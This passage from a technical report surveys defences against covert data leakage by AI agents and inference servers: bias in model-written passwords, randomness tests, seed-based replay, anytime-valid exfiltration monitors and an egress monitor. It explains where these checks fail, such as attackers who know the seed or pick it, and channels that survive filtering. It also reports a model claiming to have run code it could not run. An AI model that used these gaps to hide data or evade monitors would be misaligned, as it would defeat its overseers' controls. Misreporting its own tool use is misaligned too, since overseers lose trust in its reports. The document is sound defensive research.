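The problem extends beyond strings. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 tasks that each called for a random value from a particular distribution, and collected 100 answers to each. A model failed a task only if its answers showed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap so large that a perfect sampler would produce one less than once in 10,000 tries. This standard is lenient, allowing a gap of about 0.22, but no model passed as many as 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, while the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B passed 18 percent. Reasoning was turned off in these runs, and turning it on helped somewhat.

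### Passwords

These habits can greatly reduce the entropy of passwords. For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a password in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times.

A random 16-character password using the 70 characters that Irregular counted would have about 98 bits of entropy. Irregular added up the entropy at each position in the model's passwords and got about 27 bits. The true figure is probably lower, because this method treats the positions as independent. The passwords were also easier to guess than even 27 bits would suggest, since an attacker who tried the most common one first would have been right 36 percent of the time.

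None of the 50 passwords repeated a character. Only about 16 percent of random passwords of this kind have no repeats, so the model avoids repetition, the same pattern West and Potts found in lists of numbers.

For GPT-5.2, Irregular could read some of the token probabilities directly. It estimated that one 20-character password had 20 bits of entropy, whereas a random password of that length would have more than 120. The model assigned a probability of 99.7 percent to the fifteenth character.

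Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, did not stop Claude from repeating passwords. Most of Irregular's tests used a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest available for Claude, its most common password still came up twice in ten tries.

The security company GitGuardian repeated the experiment with 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique, while the GPT-5 models never repeated a password. GPT-5.2's passwords were still not random, since more than half contained the pair "7!", about 4,500 times the rate expected by chance.

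GitGuardian then built simple statistical models of which character tends to follow which. These identified which language model had written a new password 55 percent of the time, and which company had made that language model 65 percent of the time. Of 34 million passwords found on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, they flagged 28,000 as written by a language model. That total is uncertain because a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,200 would alone produce about as many flags.

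### The NIST test suite

An auditor might check for such patterns with a standard set of randomness tests. The best known set is NIST's, which Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) describe in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*. Its 15 tests cover different kinds of pattern in a sequence of bits. Some check whether ones and zeros are equally common, in the whole sequence or in blocks of it. Others examine the lengths of runs of identical bits, count short patterns, or check for cycles. The linear complexity test finds the shortest circuit of a simple type that could reproduce the sequence.

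Each test gives a p-value, the probability that a perfect generator would produce a sequence at least as irregular in that respect. For the simplest test, on a sequence of n bits with n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, it is

p = erfc(|n₁ − n₀| / √(2n))

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 toward 0 as the imbalance grows. In 1,000 bits, 530 ones give a p-value of 0.058, and 550 ones give 0.0016. With the usual threshold of 0.01, the sequence with 530 ones passes and the one with 550 fails.

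At this threshold, each test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the 15 tests were independent, about 14 percent of truly random sequences would fail at least one. The tests also typically need a million bits of data, which the hospital agent would take almost six days to produce at one version 4 UUID a minute.

Rukhin and colleagues warn that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, calls NIST's test suite harmful because very weak generators pass it. One of the sample generators in NIST's document has only about two billion possible starting values, so a computer could quickly try them all.

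Another of the sample generators produces blocks of 512 bits whose first bit is zero about 84 percent of the time. The suite doesn't seem to detect this bias, which adds only about 660 zeros in a million bits, not much more than the standard deviation of 500. Somebody who knew how the generator worked could find the bias by checking the first bit of a few dozen blocks. Murdoch and Lewis used the same kind of knowledge when they tested packet headers against the code that produced them.

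Saarinen also notes that the output of standard cryptographic algorithms passes the tests even when nothing about it is secret. Competently encrypted messages therefore pass too.

### Recognizing a model by its random bits

The suite is more useful for comparing imperfect sources than for certifying good ones. *FLIPS* uses it to distinguish instances of language models. An instance is a model together with its exact settings, such as its temperature, its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and any compression of its weights. Regulators might want to know whether a company is running the same instance they audited.

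Richardeau and colleagues made 237 instances from 25 openly available models and asked each for random sequences of 500 symbols, with only two different symbols in each sequence. They converted the answers to bits and calculated 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from the NIST suite. A classifier then learned which combinations of statistics were typical of each instance.

Given 32 sequences from an unknown instance, the classifier correctly identified which of the 237 instances had produced them about 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.4 percent of the time, and an earlier method that the researchers adapted for comparison reached 33 percent at best. The classifier hardly ever confused one underlying model with another. Most of its mistakes were between instances of the same model, particularly those with different system prompts.

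The paper's first version reported 96 percent accuracy with eight sequences. That result came from a coding error that filled in missing test values in a way that revealed the correct answer. Without the error, the original method reached 25 percent. The improved method reaches 60 percent with eight sequences.

Models did much better on the NIST tests when the two symbols were 0 and 1 than when they were arbitrary words. But the classifier recognized the models about equally well in both cases, and across the 237 instances, randomness had almost no correlation with the classifier's accuracy.

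The classifier performs far worse on instances that were not in its training data. When 10 percent of the instances were new, it flagged 41 percent of the samples from those instances, and 77 percent of all the samples it flagged were false alarms.

### What an auditor can conclude

A string that fails a randomness test does not necessarily contain a message. All six models that Guo and colleagues tested failed decisively, though nobody had given them a message to hide. Given enough text, an auditor who flagged every nonrandom source would flag practically every model that writes its own strings.

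An encrypted message would stand out in a log of such strings because it would be too random. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its most common password 36 percent of the time. Passwords made from encrypted data would practically never include that password. If the model's ordinary passwords for the same prompt and settings came from the same distribution, ten in a row would lack it by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

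As with packet headers, a sender can avoid this test by imitating the expected pattern, but must then hide less data. Each of these passwords could then hide at most about 27 bits, instead of 98. This helps the auditor, although three such passwords could still carry a 56-bit secret.

The baseline has to fit the agent closely. The differences between instances in *FLIPS* suggest that a new system prompt or model version could cause false alarms, much as a new version of Linux would with Murdoch and Lewis's tests. The models in these studies are also older than the leading models of December 2026, so an auditor would have to repeat the measurements on current models.

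Short strings are also hard to test. Detecting a KS gap of 0.118 at the usual 5 percent threshold takes roughly 130 characters, or about nine of the strings in the study by Guo and colleagues. A pattern such as a common beginning can reveal that a model wrote a single string, but GitGuardian's results show how often such guesses are wrong.

The most serious problem is that an innocent agent can also produce perfectly random strings by calling a generator. Irregular found that the coding tool Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, usually called a generator when asked to "generate" a password but tended to write the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Some coding agents often generated passwords properly when asked for a "secure" database server, but sometimes didn't when the request was plainer. A sudden switch from biased to uniform strings may therefore mean only that somebody phrased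 a task differently.

Uniform output does not prove that an agent ran a program, because a model might also reduce its bias without using a tool. Guo and colleagues had models write two strings and compare them character by character, which largely canceled out the preferences common to both. Measured by the KS statistic, the resulting random numbers were closer to the target distribution than those from two other prompting methods in 24 of 25 cases.

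### Logging the call to a generator

When an agent gets its strings from a proper random number generator, they have no bias for an auditor to compare, so the evidence has to come from a record of the call. An operating system's generator draws on unpredictable events that nobody records, so an auditor can't reproduce its output later, which is what Valsorda tried to do with the seeds of the NIST curves.

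The platform should keep this record, because a model's own account is unreliable. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers in seven languages. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning, and in more than 60 percent of cases it proposed using a Python function. It could not run code, but it often claimed to have done so and reported a result.

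When an agent uses a random generator, the log has to show which program ran, what it returned and whether the agent used that value unchanged. If the agent wrote the program, someone has to read the code, because a script can output encrypted data instead of random bytes. Irregular also saw GPT-5.2-Codex choose one password in its reasoning and give the user a different one. That was probably a harmless mistake, but a log that recorded only the first password would have missed the change.

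The log must also include calls whose results the agent discarded. An agent that generates 1,000 identifiers and uses one of them can convey up to about 10 bits through its choice, even if every identifier came from a sound generator. An agent with a good reason to retry, such as a name that is already taken, should need very few attempts, so a limit on calls would rarely interfere with its work.

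Logging passwords and keys would create a new way for them to leak, so the platform can store a hash of each value instead and compare it with the hash of what the agent used. Hashing is safe for a 122-bit identifier because nobody can try all the possibilities, but an attacker with the hash of a password that a model wrote itself could test the model's likely choices in seconds.

Irregular recommends technical controls that prevent agents from writing their own passwords or replace the ones they write, and treats written instructions to the agent as secondary. If a platform inserts the value itself and doesn't let the agent choose among several, there is also no need to compare logs. The platform must still prevent the agent from putting its own strings in the same place.

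## Sampling seeds and replaying a model's output

A language model's ordinary prose is also partly random, because sampling software draws each token according to the model's probabilities. An intruder who controls the server can replace these draws with choices that encode stolen data. If those choices occur as often as the probabilities require, no statistical test of the text can expose them. But the original draws come from a pseudorandom generator, so an auditor who knows its seed can repeat them and determine which tokens the server should have sent.

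### How a seed picks a token

For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit, a number that is higher for likelier tokens. The serving program vLLM then uses the Gumbel-max method. From the seed, it generates a random number gᵢ for each token i, following a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It picks the token with the highest total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Over many seeds, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities at that temperature require.

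Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The sky is" at temperature 1, and only three tokens are possible. The logits in this example are the natural logarithms of the probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Noise from seed A | Total | Noise from seed B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.200 | −0.711 | 0.300 | −0.211 |
| clear | 0.3 | −1.204 | 1.500 | 0.296 | 1.000 | −0.204 |
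| gray | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.400 | −1.903 | −0.500 | −2.803 |

Both seeds pick "clear", even though "blue" is twice as likely overall. An auditor who knows only the probabilities has to accept any of the three words. A sender who chose among them at the right frequencies could therefore hide up to 1.3 bits, the entropy of the draw. An auditor who also knows the seed expects one particular word, so the sender can't hide a message in the choice.

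Some other programs draw one random number per token and use it to select from the list of probabilities. The seed fixes the result in the same way, so an auditor can check those programs too.

### Checking a response by replay

For a replay, the platform records the prompt, the seed and the response, and a trusted server later repeats the computation with its own copy of the model. At each position, the trusted server takes the preceding tokens that the first server actually sent and works out which token the seed would have picked next. If it generated a whole new response to compare with the original, the rest of the text would diverge after one different token.

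The trusted server already has the whole response, so it can process every position in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating text. The check requires the model's weights, so outside customers can use it only on open models.

Other ways of verifying a model's output are slower or weaker. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets a server prove mathematically that it did a computation correctly, takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Some methods record a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, but an intruder could write any text and run it through the model afterward to get a valid fingerprint.

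A check that compares the text with the model's probabilities but doesn't use the seed is easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues ran a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until its tokens were as predictable, on average, as those of the genuine model. A detector based on average predictability did little better than chance, while the check that used the seed still worked.

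### Why honest replays differ

Honest servers don't always reproduce each other's tokens, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

The order of addition depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, other requests in the same batch can also affect which subnetworks handle a token.

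The errors are tiny and usually matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. With seed A in the example, "clear" leads by 1.007, so no ordinary rounding error would change which token is chosen. With seed B it leads by only 0.007, so rounding error might lead an honest server to send "blue".

Karvonen and colleagues say that more than 98 percent of tokens match under a shared seed, but the figure depends on the setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, they compared several servers with a reference server that used one H200 GPU:

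| Server being checked | Tokens that matched |
|---|---|
| Honest, same type of GPU and same software | Nearly 100% |
| Honest, work split among four H200 GPUs | 98% |
| Honest, one A100 GPU | 97% |
| Honest, different serving software | 95% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 85% |

Counting mismatches is a poor test. A server using the wrong seed still matched 85 percent of the time, because at most positions one token has nearly all the probability and the noise rarely changes which token is chosen. The server with the wrong temperature matched more often than three of the four honest servers.

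Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how far the server's token fell short of the expected one. A matching token scores zero. A server that sent "blue" would score 1.007 with seed A but only 0.007 with seed B. They cap extreme scores and average the results over many tokens. With 300 tokens, this measure ranked the compressed version of Qwen3-30B-A3B as more suspicious than an honest server more than 99.9 percent of the time.

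Smaller faults took more tokens to detect. When the honest comparison included both A100 and H200 GPUs, the measure ranked the server with the wrong temperature as more suspicious only 77 percent of the time, even with 10,000 tokens. When the hardware matched, a few thousand tokens were enough.

Deciding what counts as honest variation takes some judgment. The different serving software in the table produced discrepancies so large that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. They also checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Two diverged from the reference, probably in large part because they formatted prompts with an older template. An auditor who treated every divergence as tampering would have wrongly accused them.

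A provider can remove most of the noise by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. On fixed hardware, any mismatch would then be suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use several types of GPU and their own software.

### Bounding what an intruder can send

Rinberg and colleagues used this near-repeatability to limit theft of a model's weights. They describe the theft as a game between a warden and two conspirators, an intruder on the server and an accomplice outside. The conspirators first agree on a method. A random n-bit secret and a random seed are then drawn, and the intruder writes a response meant to convey the secret. The warden, who knows the seed, inspects the response. The conspirators win if the warden lets it through and the accomplice recovers every bit. The secret is random because it stands for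 the weights, which the paper treats as incompressible.

Two numbers describe how good the warden is. One is the false-positive rate, and the other is ε, the conspirators' chance of winning beyond the 2⁻ⁿ they would get by guessing. If the warden would accept S different responses to a given prompt and seed, then

ε ≤ (S − 1) / 2ⁿ

For example, if the warden would accept any of 1,024 responses, the conspirators can convey 10 bits reliably, but their chance of conveying a 20-bit secret is at most about 1 in 1,000. The limit depends only on what the warden accepts, so it also applies to methods nobody has thought of yet.

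Rinberg and colleagues decide which tokens to accept by estimating the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, which is the probability that an honest server with the recorded seed would have sent a particular token, given the usual numerical noise. If the noise in each token's total has a standard deviation of 0.01, an honest server with seed B would send "blue" about 31 percent of the time, so the warden should accept it. With seed A, the gap is more than 70 standard deviations of the noise, so "blue" is practically impossible.

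Each position can carry at most log₂ A bits, where A is the number of tokens that would pass there. If only "clear" passes, the position can carry nothing, and if "blue" passes as well, it can carry up to 1 bit.

The estimate wrongly gave about 0.1 percent of the honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore divided failing tokens into two groups. A failing token that is still among the model's top choices, for example the top eight, is "suspicious" and counts as at most 3 bits. Any other failing token is "dangerous" and counts as a free choice from the whole vocabulary, or about 16 bits.

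The scheme was tested on four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to smuggle out data. At that rate, if a provider sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The results were slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

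The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an intruder who can fill all the traffic with stolen data. Such responses would be gibberish, and much simpler filters could catch them. The slowdown is probably smaller for an intruder who writes natural text. With the same sampling settings, Karvonen and colleagues measured an average of about 0.4 bits of entropy per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the 0.5 percent refers to the 16 bits of a free choice, it equals 0.08 bits per token, so the replay reduces what this intruder can hide by a factor of about five.

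The replay helps more when the accomplice can choose the prompts. The accomplice could ask for a long list of random numbers, in which the intruder could otherwise hide far more than 0.4 bits per token, but the seed determines those numbers too.

Rinberg and colleagues give two false-positive rates that differ by a factor of 100. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent of honest tokens, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 1 token in 10,000. They present the results as plots, with no table to settle which is right. About 99 percent of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one flagged token at a rate of 1 percent, compared with about 5 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent.

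The limit is tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, about 2 percent of positions had more than one acceptable token, usually two. If the intruder also has little time to search for favorable responses, the limit is close to 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token response. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified model and note that an intruder might find prompts that produce more such positions. Even at that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit in 26 such responses.

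### What the replay has to trust

The limits hold only under several assumptions:

- the verification server runs its code faithfully and doesn't leak data itself;
- the log contains every prompt, response and seed, and nobody can alter it;
- the intruder can't predict or influence which responses the server will check;
- no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of responses;
- every outgoing response belongs to a recorded request;
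- the intruder can't choose or influence the seed.

A provider would normally check only a sample of responses, so the choice of which ones to check has to be secret. If 1 percent of responses contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But an intruder who knew which responses the server would check could hide data only in the others.

Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) found in *Steganography Without Modification* that a freely chosen seed can carry a message. A replay from that seed would match at every token, so it would not reveal the message. Regenerating the NIST curves from their seeds had the same weakness, because it did not show how the seeds were chosen.

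Somebody other than the suspect therefore has to set the seed, or at least commit to it before the server receives the prompt. For example, a separate machine could draw the seed and record it in the log. The platform also has to limit retries, because a server that can start again with new seeds can choose among the responses.

Rinberg and colleagues aren't fully consistent about who may choose the seed. In their main description of the threat, they allow outside attackers to set seeds in their queries, but in their detailed list of assumptions, they rule out any influence over the seed. They also advise providers not to let users set it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let customers set the seed so that customers can check the service.

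The two recommendations guard against different threats. A customer who worries about a careless provider wants to control the seed, but a provider that worries about an accomplice among its customers can't allow that. The provider and customer could each contribute part of the seed, much as two parties can jointly choose a signature nonce.

Neither group tested its method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. A replay would have to repeat that procedure, and the server might have to log how it produced each token.

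### Evidence that builds up across responses

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a provider should combine the scores of many tokens into a decision. A patient intruder may leave too little evidence to detect in any one response. But an alarm that checks every token separately will eventually go off on honest traffic, even if its false-positive rate is very low.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor that combines evidence over time. The monitor first replays each response and records the margin at every mismatch, which is the gap between the two highest totals in the replay. Rounding easily explains a mismatch at a margin of 0.007, but not one at 1.007.

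The monitor checks whether the response contains a mismatch with a margin of at least each of seven thresholds, starting at zero. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 trusted responses to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure how often honest responses meet each one. They then took a cautious upper limit q for each rate, so that bad luck in a small sample would be unlikely to cause false alarms later.

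For each threshold, the evidence starts at 1. After every response the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ works like the size of a bet that the server is misbehaving. The monitor sets it before seeing the response, based on earlier ones, and bets nothing unless mismatches have been more common than q.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the largest bet allowed at that rate. A mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If an honest server produces such mismatches in 10 percent of its responses, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an intruder raises the rate to 60 percent, the evidence typically doubles with each response and passes 200 after about seven or eight responses.

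The monitor averages the evidence from the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and never has favorable odds has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200 dollars, however long the game lasts. The same bound limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent over the monitor's whole lifetime. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for the chance that they measured the honest rates too low, for a total of 1 percent.

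The guarantee depends on the honest rates staying the same. A new GPU, a software update or a different mix of prompts could make honest mismatches more common, and the provider would have to measure the rates again. The server also has to be uncompromised during the original measurement, because otherwise the monitor would accept the intruder's mismatches as normal.

The researchers tested the monitor against two kinds of attacker on four open models. The first attacker doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the replay will produce. The second knows the seed and can tell where an honest server's output might also have differed from the replay. For each test, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from a pool of 250. The second attacker leaked data at three rates, roughly 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 bits per token.

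| Model | Honest responses with at least one mismatch | Median responses before alarm, attacker without the seed | Streams caught at the three leak rates, attacker with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the attacker without the seed and raised no false alarms on honest streams. Its detection rate for the attacker with the seed ranged from 100% to zero. It did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest servers produce more mismatches at wide margins, which makes an attacker's mismatches harder to detect. Because they tested only four models, the researchers don't claim that the mixture-of-experts design caused the weaker detection.

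The streams reuse the same 250 responses, so they are not 1,000 independent tests. The attacker without the seed also leaked more data per token (0.10 to 0.18 bits), which made it easier to catch. The results don't show how quickly the monitor would detect a seedless attacker that leaked less per token.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier rule of Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It missed every stream from the attacker without the seed, because only tokens that rank low among the model's choices can count as dangerous under the rule, and this attacker's tokens all ranked high. It also flagged all the matching honest streams, because honest servers occasionally send a low-ranking token that the replay doesn't reproduce.

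In the tests where the attacker had the seed, the alarm flagged most or all of the attacks, but it also flagged at least 98 percent of the honest streams, so a warning was very weak evidence of an attack. Even a true false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per token could produce this result. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stream of 250 responses contains about 70,000 tokens, so about seven honest tokens would set off the alarm.

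The alarm's failure shows that a provider can't just turn Rinberg and colleagues' token labels into an alarm. It doesn't disprove their limit on leaked data, because they never specified when an alarm should go off, and the limit counts suspicious tokens as possible leaks whether or not anyone reacts to them. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of all three papers on replay, so the papers aren't fully independent checks on one another.

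An attacker who knows the seed may be more realistic than one who doesn't. The program that computes the logits normally also draws the tokens, so an intruder who takes over the server learns the seed. To keep the seed secret, a provider would have to draw the tokens in a separate, protected component. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume the seed stays secret once an intruder fully controls the server.

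The leaks that escape detection are slow. The highest rate that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 0.03 bits per token, and at that rate stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens. But the 250 responses in one stream could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Even the attacker without the seed could send up to about 470 bits from this model before the median alarm. A provider that needs to protect a short secret would have to hold each response until the check is complete, or keep the secret off the server.

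### Models that leak by design

A replay can't catch a model whose intended behavior is to leak, or an agent misled by planted instructions, because the trusted copy produces the same tokens. Setting the seed outside the model's control doesn't prevent such leaks either, because a model can make one token so likely that the random noise rarely changes the choice. If a token's logit is 10 higher than its only competitor's at a temperature of 1, the sampler picks the competitor about once in 22,000 draws.

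The replay can still help an auditor decide where to look. If the tokens match, the server probably did not alter the response much, so the auditor can concentrate on the model and its inputs. For the hospital agent, a matching replay shows whether the model wrote an identifier itself or copied it from the result of calling a random generator. It can't establish that the result was random, because the replay reuses it as recorded input.

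## A monitor for what agents send out

A replay checks the server, so it can't stop an agent that leaks data on its own initiative. A platform can also run an egress monitor, which inspects everything an agent sends and can rewrite or block messages before they leave. It works much like the traffic normalizers that rewrite packet headers.

The paper *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants in regulated industries such as finance and health care. The framework is a modified version of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects language models to chat services. A month later, in May 2026, Alfredo Metere published a detailed design for an egress monitor that is part of the same software. Metere's company develops the software and therefore has a commercial interest in the monitor's success.

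The design addresses a gap in two common controls. A list of approved destinations limits where an agent can send data, and a content scanner looks for known secrets or forbidden text. A harmless-looking message to an approved destination passes both, even if it contains hidden data. The monitor is designed to work even if an attacker controls the agent, as long as the attacker doesn't control the computer that runs the monitor.

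### Canonicalization comes first

Text passes through ten stages. The first is a canonicalizer, which removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and puts the fields of structured data into a standard order. A record with ten fields has about 3.6 million possible orders, so an agent could hide almost 22 bits in the order alone if the canonicalizer didn't standardize it.

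These changes are lossless in the sense that a human reader notices no difference, so the monitor can apply them to every message from the first day without deciding which ones are suspicious. Running the canonicalizer first also helps the later stages. For example, a search for a password would miss a copy with invisible characters between its letters.

The next safeguard, the taint tracker, marks sensitive values when they reach the agent and looks for them in outgoing text. By default it blocks only text that is very likely to be a credential, such as a password or access key. The tracker would miss an encrypted copy of a patient's record because it would look nothing like the original. Other stages limit such unknown encodings by estimating how much a message could hide, changing details such as whitespace, and controlling when messages leave.

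Most of these stages can damage legitimate messages. For example, changing the whitespace in a program may break it. By default, the stages therefore only log what they would have done. After studying its normal traffic, a platform can turn on enforcement for each destination separately.

### A budget for random-looking text

The entropy scanner looks for text that seems random and estimates the most data it could hide. Much of this text is base64, a common way of writing binary data with 64 printable characters. Each character can represent log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the scanner counts a string of n characters as at most 6n bits. A 64-character string can hide up to 384 bits, enough for one and a half 256-bit encryption keys.

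The scanner counts all the bits the string could carry against a capacity budget for the destination, so it doesn't have to determine whether the string contains a hidden message. The budget works like a leaky bucket that fills with the estimated bits of each outgoing message and drains at a steady rate. A message that would make the bucket overflow has to wait or be dropped.

Suppose a destination's bucket holds 1,000 bits and drains at 100 bits an hour. The agent can send two 64-character strings at once, which total 768 bits, but must then wait about an hour and a half before sending a third. Over a longer period, the drain rate limits the agent to 2,400 bits a day, or about nine encryption keys.

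Each destination has its own budget, so an agent with ten destinations can send ten times as much as an agent with one. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

### Signed images and audio

Images and audio have separate defenses. For images, the monitor reduces each color channel from 256 levels to 64, which changes a value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. In Metere's tests, 128 levels stopped a simple method of hiding data, but a sender who knew about the defense could still get data through. With 64 levels, the receiver did no better than chance at reading hidden data from either sender. Coarser rounding would also stop senders who make larger changes, but it would degrade the picture more.

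An image's average brightness can also carry data. Giving every image the same average brightness would make dark and bright pictures look alike, so the monitor allows eight levels by default. This limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image, or 3,000 bits for 1,000 images.

For audio, the monitor removes frequencies that people can't hear and sounds that are much quieter than the rest of the recording. Data converted into audible sound is harder to remove, because aggressive filtering would ruin speech and music. Metere considered training a classifier to distinguish real audio from disguised data, but rejected the idea because a careful sender could imitate the features it relied on and it would raise too many false alarms on real music.

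The monitor instead exempts media from approved producers, such as a speech synthesizer or a program that draws charts. The producer attaches a signed attestation, a statement of what kind of file it is and a hash of its contents. The monitor lets the file through unchanged only if three conditions hold:

- the hash matches the file;
- the platform approved that kind of file when the system started;
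- the signature comes from a trusted key.

The monitor scrambles everything else. If the platform hasn't approved any producers, the monitor scrambles all media, so a setup mistake may damage legitimate files but doesn't exempt suspicious ones from scrambling.

The value of this provenance check depends on who can obtain a signature. In Metere's design, a separate trusted program issues a new key each time a producer starts and keeps the private half from the producer. Until it restarts, a compromised producer can still ask that program to sign anything.

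An agent may be able to get around the monitor even when the producer is honest. For example, an agent that chooses the numbers in a chart partly controls the picture, and the signature exempts that picture from scrambling. The exemption is therefore safest for producers whose input the agent can't choose.

### Testing the monitor

For each channel, Metere wrote one program to hide data and another to recover it. In each trial of the text benchmark, the first program hid a random secret in a harmless message, the monitor processed the message, and the second program tried to recover the secret from the result. Metere ran 20 trials for each channel in each mode.

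The benchmark measures residual capacity as the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered bits. In small samples, chance matches make this estimate too high on average. Metere therefore applied the Miller–Madow correction, which for a table with r rows and c columns and N observations subtracts

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

A table comparing hidden and recovered bits has two rows and two columns, so the correction for 1,000 bits is about 0.0007 bits. If the corrected result is negative, the benchmark reports zero.

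A common shortcut is to estimate capacity from the receiver's accuracy alone. If the monitor had destroyed the message but the receiver still guessed 52 percent of the hidden bits correctly by luck, the estimate would be about 0.001 bits per hidden bit instead of zero. Mutual information avoids this error when the receiver always gives the same answer, because a constant answer contains no information about the hidden bits.

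| Where the data was hidden | Capacity removed, default mode | Capacity removed, full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible or look-alike characters (four channels) | 100% | 100% |
| Order of fields | 100% | 100% |
| Whitespace, punctuation and synonyms (three channels) | 0% | 100% |
| Base64 strings | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not reported | 100% |
| Mean | 60.2% | 100% |

In the default mode, the monitor flagged the base64 strings in every trial but did not reduce their capacity. The alert is useful for an investigation, but a short secret would have leaked before anyone read the alert. With full enforcement, the capacity fell to zero.

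The means are a poor measure of security because an agent needs only one open channel. The mean for the default mode is also hard to reproduce. The nine individual results for that mode average 55.6 percent, but Metere's mean covers eleven channels, apparently including some without their own row.

A measured capacity of zero means only that Metere's receiver recovered nothing. A better receiver might recover something from the same message, and a different hiding method might survive the monitor. The benchmark also treats a blocked message as empty, so a monitor that blocked every message would remove 100 percent of the capacity from every text channel.

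Twenty trials are few, but running more would probably add little. Mishra (2026) explains why in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, which tested three scanners that search program code for passwords and keys. Each scanner received 40 examples of each of ten types of credential and caught either all 40 of a type or none, so the test amounted to ten observations per scanner instead of 400. None of the differences in how many types they caught was statistically significant.

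Metere's trials probably have the same limitation, because trials of one channel differ mainly in the random secret. New hiding methods, preferably written by people with no stake in the result, would be a better test, and Metere invites others to add them. The broader framework's 204 tests, 58 of them simulated attacks, also came from its developer. Metere says the framework is not a compliance certification.

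In the timing test, rounding message send times left about a fifth of the channel's capacity. Sending messages at a constant rate reduced the measured capacity to zero, but it makes users wait for replies.

### Legitimate data that looks random

Metere acknowledges that the scanner deliberately overestimates capacity and can count an innocent base64 attachment or random identifier as room for hidden data. This is the main reason it only logs at first. Every trial in the text benchmark contained hidden data, so the results don't measure how often full enforcement would block innocent messages.

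Some agents would need a budget large enough to allow large leaks. The hospital agent writes 1,440 version 4 UUIDs a day, each with 32 hexadecimal digits of at most 4 bits each, so its log would need a budget of about 184,000 bits a day. If the agent chose the identifiers, it could use nearly 176,000 of those bits to leak data, enough for 686 256-bit encryption keys. A smaller budget would block part of the log whether or not it contained hidden data.

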